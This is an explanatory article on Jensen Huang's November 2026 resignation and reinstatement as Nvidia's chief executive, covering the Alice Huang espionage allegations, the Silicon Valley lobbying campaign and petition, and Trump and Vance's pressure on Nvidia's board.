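# The Trump administration and Silicon Valley campaign behind Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia in November 2026

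## Huang's resignation and the board's first refusal to take him back

Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026 and got the job back on 23 November. In between, Silicon Valley investors and founders lobbied the White House on his behalf, and President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Trump said afterwards that he had "convinced" the directors (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*). Huang told employees that the directors had decided on their own. On either account, the size of the board's reversal depends on why Huang left and how firmly the directors first refused to take him back.

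### Nvidia, its chief executive and its board

Nvidia designs the processors that developers use to train and run most large AI systems. Huang, Curtis Priem and Chris Malachowsky founded the company in 1993. It first succeeded with graphics chips for computer games, and its CUDA software later let people use those chips for general computing and then for AI, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future* (2026). Nvidia took in $115.84 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and its market value was roughly $3.8 trillion on 17 November, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026).

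Nvidia's troubles can affect people who never chose to own its stock, because it makes up about 6% or 7% of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many retirement funds track. That estimate comes from Jon Foley, head of the Financial Times' Lex column, as cited in *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (Inquisitr, 2026). Nvidia has also committed billions of dollars to cloud providers, suppliers and AI startups, some of which spend heavily on Nvidia chips. Critics call this financing circular because Nvidia's investments can come back to it as sales. Some investors feared that this support for the wider industry would weaken or collapse without Huang (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

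Their fear had some basis in how Huang ran the company. He was 63, had led Nvidia for 33 years and had no obvious successor. According to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026), around 60 executives reported to him directly, far more than is normal, and staff throughout the company emailed him their top five priorities so that he could check what they were working on. He owned about 3.6% of the stock, worth something like $140 billion, but this gave him far too few votes to protect himself from the board.

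Analysts disagreed about how much his departure would hurt Nvidia. "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein told CNBC, in remarks that Inquisitr relayed. Rasgon argued that the company owed its position to decisions Huang had made ten years before. Anshel Sag of Moor Insights & Strategy expected no near-term effect, because Huang's lieutenants were capable and had carried out his plans for years. Both views could be right if Huang's value lay in bets that take a decade to pay off. His absence would then have little effect on next quarter's sales but might greatly affect sales in 2036. Because share prices reflect expectations about the distant future, shareholders could reasonably panic even while the business ran well.

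The decision about Huang belonged to Nvidia's board of directors. Shareholders elect a company's board to oversee it, and the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. An independent director does not work for the company and has no material tie to it. Independent directors matter most when the chief executive is the problem, because he usually sits on the board too, as Huang did, and executives who report to him can hardly judge him. This safeguard was weak at Nvidia because long-time investors, business partners and friends of Huang dominated the board, according to the Bloomberg account in The Straits Times. Friendship alone does not normally disqualify a director from counting as independent, so a friend of Huang could qualify and still be slow to act against him.

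### Alice Huang and Megaspeed

The affair became public in late October, when the New York Times reported that US authorities believed a Chinese businesswoman close to Jensen Huang was a spy. The woman, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to him. An online profile that AFP found but could not verify lists past jobs at HSBC and two Chinese broadcasters. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about the mystery woman*, traces her career through Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys advanced Nvidia processors and rents out their computing power.

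Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when Alice Huang became managing director and her company became the sole owner. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner the same year and went on to buy more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In November 2023 Swiftdata bought Megaspeed, and Alice Huang soon resigned. Whether she really left is disputed. Employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running the business, and one told Culper Research, a firm that bets against the shares of companies it criticises, that she was "actually still our boss".

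Her role matters because US export controls bar or require a licence for the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries. A Chinese firm that cannot buy a restricted chip may try to get one through a buyer elsewhere or rent time on one in a foreign data centre. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China, and the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation on 16 November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed has said it will work constructively with the government.

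According to the New York Times, in Scribner's summary, China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang to gather information about Jensen Huang and to influence his attitude to selling AI chips to Chinese firms. He had publicly pushed for more such exports, but he had an ordinary commercial reason to want them, so his position is weak evidence that anyone influenced him. On 17 November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that intelligence agencies were still trying to establish the extent of her ties to the ministry and what, if anything, she had passed on. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the allegation "groundless" and a smear, in Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

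Nvidia had a problem even if the espionage claim was false. Photographs show the two together in 2024 and 2025, after she formally left Megaspeed. If the employees are right that she still ran it, Nvidia's chief executive was close to the head of a multibillion-dollar customer that the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024.

### From apology to resignation

The following account comes from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that relies heavily on unnamed sources. Since late 2025, when people inside the company questioned him, Huang had been telling friends and colleagues that he had not been unfaithful to his wife. In one of his last interviews as chief executive, he described his dealings with Alice Huang as normal. On 6 November the Financial Times cited US officials who said the relationship had been romantic. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and board secretary,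 then went to Huang's house and confronted him, and Huang confessed. Most directors still did not want to take a public position, but Teter told them they had to.

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, under a committee of independent directors with outside lawyers. The directors said they had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and they expressed confidence in him. Huang apologised to employees the same day in an email, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote. He named no one and gave no details of any relationship, took full responsibility and promised to cooperate with the investigation. Nvidia announced that on 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney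 in New York, and his firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to conduct it.

The board was still standing by Huang after he admitted an affair, even with a lawyer looking into suspected Chinese espionage. That changed on 11 November, when the New York Times reported that he had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Rasgon thought it made Huang's position much harder for the board to defend. The espionage investigation might take months, but a relationship with a subordinate was a matter of company conduct that the directors could judge without waiting for the FBI. Later reports put the number of affairs at three, two of them with Nvidia employees.

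The directors met remotely that evening and talked late into the night. By then Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value that week, including after-hours trading. The next morning Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. It thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" and gave no reason.

Whether Huang resigned or was pushed out depends partly on how those words are used. Harvey Jones, speaking for the board five days later, said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" and that the directors had accepted unanimously. Bloomberg reported that the meeting left him no choice. Other reports support Bloomberg's version. A source told Reuters beforehand that the board was meeting to decide whether to oust him, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was preparing to do so. These accounts are anonymous, but they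 come from separate newsrooms, and two of them predate the outcome. The directors probably made clear that Huang had to go, and he resigned, as chief executives often do when a board wants them out. If so, taking him back would require the directors to reverse their own judgement as well as let him withdraw his resignation.

Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. Jones, a venture investor and former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became chair of the board, a post Nvidia had never had. The board began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor.

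### The refusal of 17 November

A public campaign for Huang's return was under way by 17 November, when Nvidia was due to present its quarterly results. Huang encouraged the campaign that day by writing on X that he would be honoured to come back if the board thought it best, and that he took full responsibility for his mistakes.

At the start of the investor call, Jones said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" and that he would take no questions about the resignation or the investigation. He attributed Huang's exit to personal behaviour that conflicted with the company's code of conduct and its standards. Lichtenberg observed that none of the eight analysts who got on the line pressed him. Jones added that the board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles and wanted to appoint a permanent chief executive quickly, but would not let speed keep it from finding the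 right person.

Taken literally, Jones's statement described only what the directors intended at the time, which could change, but few people understood it that way. Reuters reported that Nvidia would not rehire Huang, and bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 9% chance of becoming the next chief executive. The favourite, at 25%, was Rene Haas, who runs the chip company Arm.

Jones, the board's chair, attributed the departure to Huang's conduct and did not claim that Huang had endangered national security. A later finding that Huang posed no security risk could therefore remove one worry about his return, but it would not resolve the complaint about his conduct.

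The board was nonetheless concerned about security, and earlier that day it had created a permanent National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, separate from the group of independent directors overseeing the Huang investigation. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, with Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri as members, and it must meet at least quarterly. Nvidia says its existing security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to Kress on daily operations. The board was responding to Washington's recent tightening of licensing for chip shipments to Southeast Asia and to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. Jones told investors that the new chief executive would have to handle these restrictions carefully, again assuming that Nvidia would appoint one.

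Kress forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, above what Wall Street expected, even assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China. She said of the leadership team, "We've got this," but conceded that employees held "diverse opinions" about the change at the top. The shares rose 4.5% in late trading, and for that evening the board could believe that Nvidia would manage without its founder.

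The interim arrangement ended less than a week later. On 23 November Nvidia announced that Huang was again its president, chief executive and a board member, effective immediately. Accounts differ on whether he was gone for 11 or 12 days, probably because some count both 12 November and 23 November.

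## How Marc Andreessen and other Silicon Valley allies lobbied for Huang

Huang's allies started lobbying within hours of his resignation on 12 November, according to the Financial Times report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. The board had not yet chosen a replacement. By the time it publicly refused on 17 November to take Huang back, his allies had been trying to change the directors' minds for five days.

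### The "war room" and its members

The Financial Times first described the campaign on 15 November, while Huang's supporters were still organising it. One ally, whom the newspaper did not name, was putting together a "war room" of Silicon Valley executives to lobby Nvidia's board and seek support from the White House. *Huang’s allies form a war room* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang backed the effort. Telling the newspaper was probably part of the plan, since directors who read that powerful people support Huang may start to doubt that they can hold out.

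The allies had no quick way to force the board to reinstate Huang. Under the rules in Nvidia's 2026 proxy statement, the document that lists what shareholders can vote on, only shareholders who have held at least 15% of the stock for at least a year can ask for a special meeting. At Nvidia's market value on 17 November, 15% of the company was worth about $570 billion. Even with Huang's own 3.6%, the allies would have needed support from the owners of about $430 billion more in stock. Persuading the board was far more practical, and the government was well placed to do so because it licenses Nvidia's exports.

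After the reinstatement, the Financial Times published a fuller account that listed five members of the alliance. Raw Story's *Shadowy tech alliance's covert push to save Huang comes to light* (2026) repeats the list: Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick; Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner, who run the technology investment firms Atreides Management and Altimeter Capital, respectively; Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and John Underwood, an executive at Goldman Sachs.

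Of the five, only Baker and Gerstner are linked to a specific act. Within a day of Huang's exit, they sent the board an open letter urging it to keep "all options on the table, including the potential return of Jensen Huang". The request was modest, since the board could have agreed to it and still hired someone else. But they made it publicly and under their own names, so the letter is the firmest evidence of what anyone in the group did.

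The group did the rest of its work in private. Its members spent days lobbying the White House and other influential people in Washington, but Raw Story does not say who spoke to which official. Kalanick and Underwood appear only as members. Stanciuc and Raw Story both summarize the same Financial Times report, so their agreement does not corroborate it. People in a winning campaign also have a reason to exaggerate their role to reporters afterwards.

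### Andreessen's part

Andreessen had long-standing ties to Vance and had publicly supported Trump, but the evidence does not show that he lobbied either man himself. Raw Story includes him in the group but does not attribute any call, letter or meeting to him. It does not say whether he spoke to Vance, Trump or both, and it gives no date for anything he did.

Senior people at his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, joined the public campaign by signing the petition for Huang's return, according to an MIT Technology Review story that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Their signatures show where the firm's leadership leaned, but not whom Andreessen called. We can say only that one newspaper, relying at least partly on unnamed sources, counted him among those who worked for Huang's return.

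### The call between Huang and Vance

The most valuable thing any ally did may have been to set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President Vance. On the call, Huang defended his positions on export controls and his dealings with Megaspeed, the chip customer under criminal investigation. Raw Story does not name the ally, but it repeats an unnamed source's remark to the Financial Times that all the important people in technology were "beating his door down", apparently meaning Vance's.

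It is unclear whether the call brought Vance into the affair or came after he had joined it. Raw Story, writing on Tuesday 24 November, dates it to "last week". The New York Times, in Stanciuc's summary, reported that Trump asked Vance to talk to Huang after returning from China at the end of that week, and that the two men spoke privately over the weekend. Representatives of both men declined to comment to the newspaper. The two reports may describe one conversation that Trump wanted and an ally arranged. If there were two, the allies could have reached Vance before Trump asked him to talk to Huang, and they would deserve more of the credit.

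Trump liked Huang without any persuasion from the allies. He had urged Huang to keep fighting even before the resignation, as Napier-Raman (2026) notes in *Sex-Mad CEO’s Trumpy Comeback Scheme Leaks*. Huang regularly attended events at the White House and at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. He also advised the administration on AI and gave heavily to the president's ballroom project, according to Madhani and Rugaber. Yet Napier-Raman also reported on 15 November that Trump had called for Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, to run Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Madhani and Rugaber's account, in which Trump began working for Huang's return almost at once. Cook may have been a fallback, or Trump may not have settled on Huang by that weekend, in which case lobbying could have made a real difference.

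Vance's connections to technology investors go back much further than Trump's acquaintance with Huang. Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as writing that Trump had not even heard of Huang when his second term began. Before he entered politics, Vance worked at Mithril Capital, a venture capital firm that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, and then started his own firm, Narya, with money from Thiel, Andreessen and others. Thiel later spent about $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024, just after Trump chose Vance as his running mate.

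At least one member of the war room had once trusted Vance with his money. This explains why Vance might take such people's calls, but it does not show that Andreessen called him. Vance may have recruited the allies as well as listened to them. Political Wire's *Huang’s Return Shows Vance’s Influence* (2026) quotes a Semafor passage in which an unnamed source said Vance used longstanding relationships in Silicon Valley and business to strengthen the case for Huang.

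Others in the administration were harder to win over. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned in a memo earlier in the year of counterintelligence risks from Huang's affair, Semafor reported. Politico later judged that the episode could hurt Vance by reminding increasingly tech-sceptical voters of his Silicon Valley ties, according to Political Wire's *Vance Gets Veeped* (2026).

There is stronger evidence for what Vance did next than for what the allies did to enlist him. Trump praised Vance's role on television, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said on 1 December that Huang had told lawmakers that Vance urged the board to reinstate him (Lotz 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*).

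### Musk, Graham and the petition

The public campaign is much easier to document. A petition began circulating on social media on Friday 13 November, the day after Huang resigned, and Elon Musk signed it. So did Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, whom *Jensen Huang weighs Nvidia CEO comeback as ally plans ‘war room’* (Chu, 2026) lists among the backers. Several influential Nvidia researchers also signed.

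The petition gathered signatures quickly. TechCrunch counted more than 115,000 by Saturday afternoon, according to Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026). The New Indian Express's *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026) reported 133,326 on the campaign's website, "Stand with Jensen", and Napier-Raman put the total above 150,000 on Sunday. The highest figure, 175,000, comes from TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'*.

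All of these numbers come from the campaign's own counter, and Inquisitr cautioned that nobody had independently verified the total or how the site categorized signers. Even an accurate count would have given the directors little evidence of what Nvidia's owners wanted, because signers did not have to own shares. The petition did show that prominent people would defend Huang openly, days after the most embarrassing stories about him. That mattered because a board has less to fear from keeping out a disgraced executive if it expects the industry to shun him.

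Although researchers signed the petition, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* reported that some Nvidia employees did not want Huang back.

Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, made the boldest claim about the campaign's breadth, writing on Friday 20 November that he had never known the tech world "to be more unanimous about anything". He said everyone in tech thought the directors had made a huge mistake except the directors themselves, and "they are not in tech". Nolan confirms that many founders were calling for Huang's return that day.

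He also overstated the support for Huang. The ally who spoke to the Financial Times for its first report had claimed only that "everyone that matters in tech outside the frontier labs loves Jensen". Frontier labs, which build the most advanced AI models, are among the most important buyers of Nvidia's chips, so this is a large exception. Graham's joke about the directors is wrong about at least one of them, because Jones, the chair, had run Synopsys.

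### The allies' arguments and the objections to them

The best argument for Huang starts with the long-term bets that made Nvidia dominant, which a hired manager focused on the next few quarters might well have refused to make. If Huang is the person most likely to make the next such bet, shareholders lose something with his departure that a competent caretaker can't replace, even if sales hold up for years.

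The damage could also spread to the cloud providers and AI startups that Nvidia finances. A successor without a founder's authority might struggle to justify the same commitments, and companies that had planned around Nvidia's money would suffer for a scandal they had no part in. After the reinstatement, Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives & Co. said it was the move the board "had to make" for the American technology sector.

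The petition also questioned the fairness of Huang's removal. It noted that Nvidia had announced an outside investigation that was not yet finished, and said, "We are concerned that Jensen was removed without meaningful due process." It called for his reinstatement while the investigation continued, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk, tech leaders sign petition to reinstate Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

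This is a good argument against the spying allegations. US officials had suspicions about Alice Huang, but nobody had published evidence that Jensen Huang gave her anything, and it would be harsh to end a career over what an investigation might find. The argument is much weaker against Jones's complaint about Huang's personal conduct. One participant in the campaign told the Financial Times that "having an affair with a subordinate is a fireable offense."

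Other boards have acted on that view. Madhani and Rugaber list Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's, Bernard Looney of BP and Brian Krzanich of Intel among executives forced out over infidelity or inappropriate relationships. Krzanich's case is the closest, since Intel also makes chips. Huang's allies could reply that none of those men had founded his company or mattered as much to it, but that would be a request for an exception based on talent, which has little to do with due process.

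Bringing Huang back before the investigation ended would also have made it harder for investigators to get candid answers from employees, because he would once again have controlled their pay and promotion. A committee of independent directors can shield its lawyers from a chief executive's interference, but it cannot easily stop witnesses from worrying about their careers.

Several people doubted that Nvidia needed Huang, or that he could return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox News on 15 November that if Nvidia were a bank with such compliance failures, regulators would already be inside and many of its executives would lose their jobs. He asked whether the company had used shell companies to sell chips to China, demanded answers from the board within 10 days and wanted it to look outside the company for its next leader. Bessent had changed his tone by 22 November, which the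 campaigners took as a sign that they were winning. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who studies chief executives, wrote, "There is no comeback here," but Huang was reinstated within a week.

Early evidence on whether Huang was irreplaceable was mixed. Nvidia's shares had fallen steeply, which suggests that investors valued him highly, though they were also reacting to the investigations. In his absence, Colette Kress issued a sales forecast that beat Wall Street's expectations. Neither fact can settle the allies' best argument, which is about the long run. But if directors accept that a chief executive is too valuable ever to remove, they are no longer supervising him.

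In Talking Points Memo's *Techlords and Billionaires Mobilize for Jensen Huang Restoration*, Josh Marshall thought that some of Huang's supporters would accept that. In his reading, they faulted Huang for failing to control his board, whatever he had done. Marshall connected this to "founder mode", the belief, common in Silicon Valley, that founders should keep direct command of their companies. Many technology companies are structured to give founders control even when they own little of the stock. Marshall granted that the idea is not crazy, but he objected that boards "should either exist or they shouldn't". Nvidia's shareholders had invested in a company whose directors could remove its founder, and Huang's allies were asking those directors to act as though he had secured control when he hadn't.

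### What the allies stood to gain

Many of Huang's supporters had a financial stake in the policies he defended. MIT Technology Review found that a significant group of the petition's signers were senior figures at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm Sequoia Capital and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It said they had a vested interest in open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run without depending on a large technology company. Venture capitalists profit when the startups they invest in can build on such models instead of paying a big company for access.

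Huang had become a leading defender of open-source AI before policymakers. Critics among them worry that downloadable models lack guardrails and give the lead to China, where developers make the strongest ones. Huang's own troubles made that debate harder for his side. On the day Huang resigned, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published research suggesting that Chinese AI companies had far more access to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips than previously estimated.

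The financial interests of the five war room members are harder to assess. Atreides and Altimeter have both disclosed Nvidia shares in the past, but reports on the campaign did not establish what either firm or any of the five men held in November 2026. Andreessen's clearest interest is through his firm, whose startups benefit from cheap models and plentiful chips. Musk, who was not in the group, runs companies that buy huge numbers of Nvidia processors.

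A financial interest does not make an argument wrong. Someone who had invested heavily in Nvidia would have had good reason to study whether it could thrive without Huang, and would have lost money by backing a bad chief executive. An investor in startups that depend on Nvidia's financing or on open models has a greater conflict of interest. That investor might want Huang back because he was generous with Nvidia's capital or useful in Washington, whether or not his return served the stockholders to whom the directors owed their duties.

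## The White House account: Trump and Vance persuaded the directors

Huang's allies could argue that Nvidia needed him, but unlike Trump and Vance, they could not tell the directors whether the US government considered him a security threat or planned to charge him with a crime. According to the White House, officials answered both questions for the board over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, and this persuaded the directors. Several newsrooms reported the contacts between officials and directors, but the claim that these contacts changed the directors' minds rests largely on Trump's word.

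### Trump's public statements

Trump's public support for Huang's return began mildly. On Monday 16 November, as he left for the Philippines and China, he told reporters "I would not mind that", according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* (2026). He said Huang had "learned a big lesson" and that he did not know whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. A director could have taken this as permission to rehire Huang, but hardly as a request. The next day Jones told investors that the board did not intend to rehire him.

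By Friday 20 November, Trump was saying that Huang should "make a big apology and go back". Huang could easily meet the first condition, since he had already apologised to Nvidia's employees in writing on 8 November. But his return was up to the directors, who had ruled it out three days before Trump's remark, so Trump was now openly disagreeing with them.

On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. The directors reportedly met late that night, a few hours after the post (Gioino, 2026). *'Totally involved'*, Gioino's article, also quotes a Truth Social message in which Trump wrote that the country "needs Jensen's leadership at NVIDIA" for the sake of the company and the American economy. The directors could therefore have known what the president wanted before they voted, whether or not anyone telephoned them.

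Esposito (2026), in *Trump’s Wingman in Sex-Mad CEO’s Comeback Revealed*, reports that Trump congratulated the board on an "absolutely GREAT" decision after Monday's announcement. Trump wrote that the United States had no reason to believe Huang's return posed any risk to national security. He added that the attorney general had confirmed that the government "does not possess evidence that he has engaged in any unlawful conduct".

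Trump then shared a doctored version of the photograph that shows him raising his fist just after a gunman shot at him in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. The altered image replaces Trump with Huang, who is holding a bra. Six days earlier, Jones had described Huang's behaviour as a breach of the company's code of conduct, and the president was now treating it as a joke.

### The CNBC interview

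Trump gave his fullest account on Monday 23 November in a phone interview with Eamon Javers of CNBC. The two sentences that made headlines were "I spoke to them, let me put it that way" and "I convinced them." ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I made the deal."

Trump was vaguer about how he had done it. Javers asked when he had last spoken to Huang and whether the two had been in touch over the weekend. According to the transcript in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump replied that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", which answered neither question. He told CNBC that he had been "represented" at the board's meeting, but he would not name the person who spoke for him. He did not say whether he had dialled in himself, and reports conflict on whether he did.

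"Directly and indirectly" could therefore cover anything from a speech to the whole board to a single call with one director while aides handled the rest. Trump also said he did not know the board members: "I think I know one, maybe." Friendship or personal trust is therefore unlikely to have won them over. If he persuaded them, he did so through what the presidency let him offer or threaten. He can report what he told the directors, but because he barely knows them, he is badly placed to say why each of them voted as they did.

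Some of his remarks suggest that the directors bargained. They "did ask for assurance on the national security threat", he said, and the government gave it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot". That exchange is more consistent with "I made the deal" than with the directors simply giving in.

Other remarks suggest pressure. Trump praised the directors for their courage and called them "very, very reasonable". He said that "some other board would have fought it", which he thought would have been a disaster. People do not usually talk about fighting advice, so Trump seems to have understood that he was pushing the directors towards something they might have resisted. He did not say what would have happened if they had resisted.

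Jones had told investors that Huang resigned voluntarily, but Trump contradicted the company. He first said that Huang had left, then that perhaps the board had forced him to, and then, "That's actually what did happen." He said the directors had at first done "not such a great job" and suggested they could have chosen something short of termination. Nothing he said shows how he knew. But his account matches Bloomberg's report that the board left Huang no choice, and it gave him no obvious advantage, since a forced exit made the directors he was praising look worse.

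Stanciuc quotes Trump as saying that the fall in Nvidia's shares had helped him, and that it was "a lot easier to convince them yesterday" than a week and a half before. A week and a half before that Sunday was about 12 November, the day Huang resigned. Trump may have tried to persuade the directors then and failed, or he may only have meant that it would have been harder. If he did try, the board turned down the president as well as Huang's friends in Silicon Valley when it refused on 17 November.

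#### What he said about the investigations

Trump told Javers that the government had done "a very thorough investigation" and that Huang "did nothing wrong", apart from bad judgement in "somewhat unrelated incidents". Asked what the attorney general had told him about possible criminal liability over export controls, Trump said officials had done a study and felt that Huang himself was "exonerated", then added, "I don't know what word you want to use." ABC News asked the White House which investigation Trump meant.

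Exoneration normally means that someone has finished investigating and cleared the suspect. In his own post that day, he said only that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct, which a prosecutor can truthfully say halfway through an inquiry.

In the same answer, Trump said that Huang was in the business of selling chips, and that if he sold them to somebody who then resold them, "that's a problem that they may have into the future. Who knows." US officials suspect something close to this kind of resale in the Megaspeed case. So even by Trump's account, the government had cleared Huang personally without establishing what had happened to Nvidia's chips.

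Javers also raised a New York Times report that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security during the affair. "Well, who isn't in contact?" Trump answered. He said that China speaks to everybody, including him, and that this does not make people bad. This is a poor reply, because a president meets Chinese officials openly and with his advisers' knowledge. Contact alone may prove little, but the allegation was that the ministry had recruited Alice Huang.

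#### Xi Jinping's opinion of Huang

Trump had just returned from a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, when he told CNBC that they had discussed Huang "at length". According to Trump, Xi called Huang the most brilliant person in the world at his business. A few minutes later, Trump said he was surprised that Xi "really doesn't know much about him" except that Huang is a brilliant man.

Xi knew so little about Huang that the two presidents probably could not have discussed him at length unless Trump did most of the talking. In any case, Xi's praise should have carried little weight with Nvidia's directors, because it was no reason to worry less about Chinese influence on Huang.

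#### The White House's statement

Trump's communications director, Steven Cheung, backed him up the same day. Cheung told Gioino that the president "was totally involved" and called the reinstatement "a great decision by the NVIDIA board". *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave Newsweek the same words, so this was a prepared line. The White House wanted the public to know that Trump had intervened, but Cheung still described the decision as the board's and did not repeat Trump's claim to have convinced the directors.

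### Trump's reasons

Trump said of Huang on CNBC, "We have to protect our geniuses, and he's clearly a genius." Cheung's statement used nearly the same phrase. Trump had admired Huang before the scandal, and presented him with the National Medal of Science on 8 October, five weeks before Huang resigned. Trump said that Huang had "other chips in his brain that nobody else knows about", including the president.

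By his own admission, Trump could not judge those future chips. He also credited Huang with creating Nvidia's products almost single-handedly, though very large engineering teams build modern processors, and those engineers were still at Nvidia. Rasgon's point about Huang's long-term bets was more careful, and Trump came close to it when Javers asked whether the previous week's sell-off in technology shares had affected his thinking. "Probably so," he said, "but the bigger impact was the long term."

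His advisers put more stress on the economy. According to Madhani and Rugaber, the president had staked the country's growth on AI and worried that Huang's removal was dragging down the stock market. The largest technology firms had spent roughly $800 billion in 2026 on building data centres and equipping them with chips, many of them Nvidia's, and supporting hardware. Rising AI shares had also made American investors richer and more willing to spend. Some economists feared that growth could slow if the market kept falling after Huang's exit.

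Nvidia's shares rose 34% on Monday, Gioino reports, and the S&P 500 gained 4.7%, which Trump marvelled at during the interview. The jump is strong evidence that investors welcomed the morning's news, but that news included more than Huang's return. Investors also learned that senior officials had told Nvidia he posed no security risk, and Trump said publicly that the government had no evidence of a crime. Some of the rise may have been relief that Washington was not about to move against the company's founder, so the share price cannot show how much of it was due to Huang's talent.

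Trump's third worry was that a Chinese firm would hire Huang. Madhani and Rugaber report that he was concerned such a move could put the United States behind Beijing in AI. Explaining why other executives' scandals were not a fair comparison, he said, "This is different because the vast amount of knowledge in his brain." On the broader question of whether having Huang was a security threat, he said, "No, it's a threat to lose him."

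Trump did not name any Chinese firm that had approached Huang, and Huang had strong reasons to refuse one. His Nvidia shares would lose value if he helped a rival catch up. He was also under investigation over suspected Chinese espionage, so a job in China would have looked like a confession. The chance that he would go was probably small. The best case for taking the worry seriously is that even a small chance could matter to a president if the loss would be enormous.

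But if Huang's knowledge is so valuable to China that the United States cannot risk losing him, it is also valuable enough for Chinese intelligence to go to great lengths to get it while he works at Nvidia. Trump's comparison of the two threats does not reduce the threat of espionage, and implies that the country should accept it in order to keep him.

Trump also said that Huang "went through hell with his family", and praised Huang's wife, whom Trump knows, for supporting her husband. Madhani and Rugaber write that Trump, whose own infidelity had drawn press scrutiny, bristled at seeing a founder lose his company over affairs. Trump said on CNBC that Huang had apologised to the company, the country and his family.

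None of this addresses the complaint that Jones had made on the board's behalf. Companies restrict relationships between executives and their subordinates mainly to protect the subordinates and their colleagues, and neither a wife's forgiveness nor a talent for designing chips provides that protection. Trump offered a reason to make an exception for Huang, and he was fairly open about it when he said the case was different from others.

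### The weekend of 21 and 22 November

Late that week, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), Trump decided to do whatever he could to get Huang his job back, despite concerns in his own national security agencies about the affair and about possible chip smuggling. This timing is hard to reconcile with Madhani and Rugaber's account, in which Trump was manoeuvring almost from the moment Huang resigned.

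Trump's public statements fit the New York Times account better. If he had already been working hard for Huang's return, he would have been unlikely to say only that he "would not mind" it, unless he was hiding the effort, and he rarely hides his preferences. On CNBC he said that he felt "more strongly" as he watched what was happening to the company. He probably sympathised with Huang from the start and may have spoken up for him early, but the organised effort began around his return from China.

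The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Political Wire, described "a frantic 48 hours" in which the president, the vice president and other senior officials passed the attorney general's assurances to board members. The directors met late on Sunday, which would put the start of the effort at about Friday night. The newspaper called the lobbying unprecedented for an American president and said its aim was "to bend a company board to his will". CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) also describes administration officials strategising over the weekend and offering the company assurances.

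#### Vance's part

Besides talking privately with Huang, Vance worked with Nvidia's board at Trump's request "to resolve the situation", the New York Times reported. According to Stanciuc, Vance sought to get the directors an assurance that the administration did not regard Huang as a national security threat and a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief before recommending Huang's return.

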